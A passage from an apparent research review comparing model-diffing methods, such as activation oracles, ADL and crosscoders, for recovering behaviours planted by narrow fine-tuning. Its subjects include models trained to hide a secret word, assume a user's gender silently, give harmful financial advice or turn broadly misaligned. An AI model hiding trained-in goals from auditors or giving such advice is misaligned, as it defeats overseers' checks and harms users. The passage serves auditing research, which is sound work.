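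The rival method in this study passed the two models' replies through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used an SAE on that third model to find latents that fired more often on one model's text. Both methods therefore worked from outputs alone, so their roughly equal performance doesn't show whether a crosscoder or ADL would have found more.

To score a hypothesis, a judge read 500 further pairs of replies without knowing which model had written which. It decided whether the described behaviour appeared and, if so, in which reply it was stronger. One hypothesis was that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice. The judge found this behaviour in only 17 pairs (3.4%), but in all 17 it was stronger in the trained model's reply. Only the method that read replies directly detected that this model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the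 original.

Both methods failed on a Gemma 2 9B model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. They correctly detected that its answers were shorter and sometimes broke off, but this was not the intended effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and that the model's answers never stated it. Better prompts might have helped, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

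### Asking a model about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, had more success with models from the same set of secret-keeping organisms. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers train to answer questions about activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add an activation $v$ to the oracle's residual stream $h$ at each one:

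$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The training data contained about a million examples, in which the oracle had to answer questions about a system prompt, classify a text or predict nearby words. None involved a fine-tuned model. Even an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions identified the gender that an organism assumed for its user 91% of the time at its best training setting, and 65% at the next best. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. But the researchers asked directly about gender, whereas Kempf and colleagues had no hint about what to look for.

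On Taboo, the oracle identified the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals. Oracles also matched or beat the best output-based methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models, so internal methods can still recover some of what a model learned from narrow data when that data is a small part of the total.

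To test model diffing, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt and asked it to describe "what is happening in this text". An agent then used the oracle's reply in place of ADL's readings. The six fine-tuned models gave bad advice, but half their training data was ordinary chat. Agents using the oracle and agents using ADL both averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for finding the subject of the bad advice. This was slightly better than agents that saw only the models' outputs. Only one of the six models was still broadly misaligned, so a higher grade may not have been possible for the rest.

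The oracle needed no tuning for this task, while ADL needed about 100 trial runs to set its steering strength. However, the formula rescales every vector to the length of $h$, so the oracle receives the same input for a difference of length 0.1 as for one of length 10 if they point the same way. It could describe a meaningless difference as fluently as an important one. Karvonen and colleagues also report that it often guesses wrong and was not trained to express uncertainty.

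*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text alone. Subtracting two activations should remove much of the text's content, making this less of a problem for diffing. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracle on facts that were not in the text. They taught models the tastes of fictional people, then gave them only a person's name and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, so at least some of the information must have come from what the model had learned.

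### From narrow fine-tuning to chat training

Internal methods had their clearest advantage on the organisms least like chat models. ADL more than doubled the share of organisms that an agent could identify when they were trained only on narrow data, but its advantage was slight when half the training data was ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues caution that real post-training produces richer changes than those in their organisms.

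Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues also applied ADL to chat training and found minimal traces or none. Training on a single broad domain left weaker traces than narrow fine-tuning did, but some were still detectable. Other methods find many differences between base and chat models. ADL can miss them because it looks for a shift that is present on unrelated text, and much of what chat training teaches applies only in certain situations. For example, if fine-tuning moves every activation by 1 unit along some direction, the average difference is 1, but if chat training moves activations by 5 units on only one token in a thousand, the average is 0.005. ADL also uses the opening words of web pages, which are unlikely to contain a request that a chat model would refuse.

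The researchers also compared false-fact organisms directly with their base models, so that the difference included all of chat training as well as the false fact. The agent did about as well as before, which is encouraging for finding planted facts in chat-trained models. But this also shows that narrow training can dominate the average difference even when the model has learned far more from chat training, so a good score on these organisms is weak evidence that ADL can describe chat training.

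The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder, which the researchers tested by examining three latents per organism. Three are enough when one or two latents account for the planted behaviour, but the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 134 chat-only latents. Finding one planted behaviour also doesn't show how many changes a method would find if there were a hundred at once, or whether it would tell them apart.

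Organisms built from chat models also avoid format as a confound, because both models in the comparison were already trained on the chat template. Tests on them therefore can't measure how often a method would mistake a base model's unfamiliarity with template tokens for something chat training added. The organisms in the table were trained on fixed sets of documents or examples, so they don't test whether a method can find what preference training or reinforcement learning adds.

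Researchers can also test a method on real post-training, where no differences were planted, by checking the differences it reports. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and their results suggested that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%. Such checks can confirm the differences a method reports, but they can't show how many it misses. To measure that, researchers could plant several behaviours in the normal training data at different stages of an open pipeline such as Tülu 3, then count how many each method recovers.
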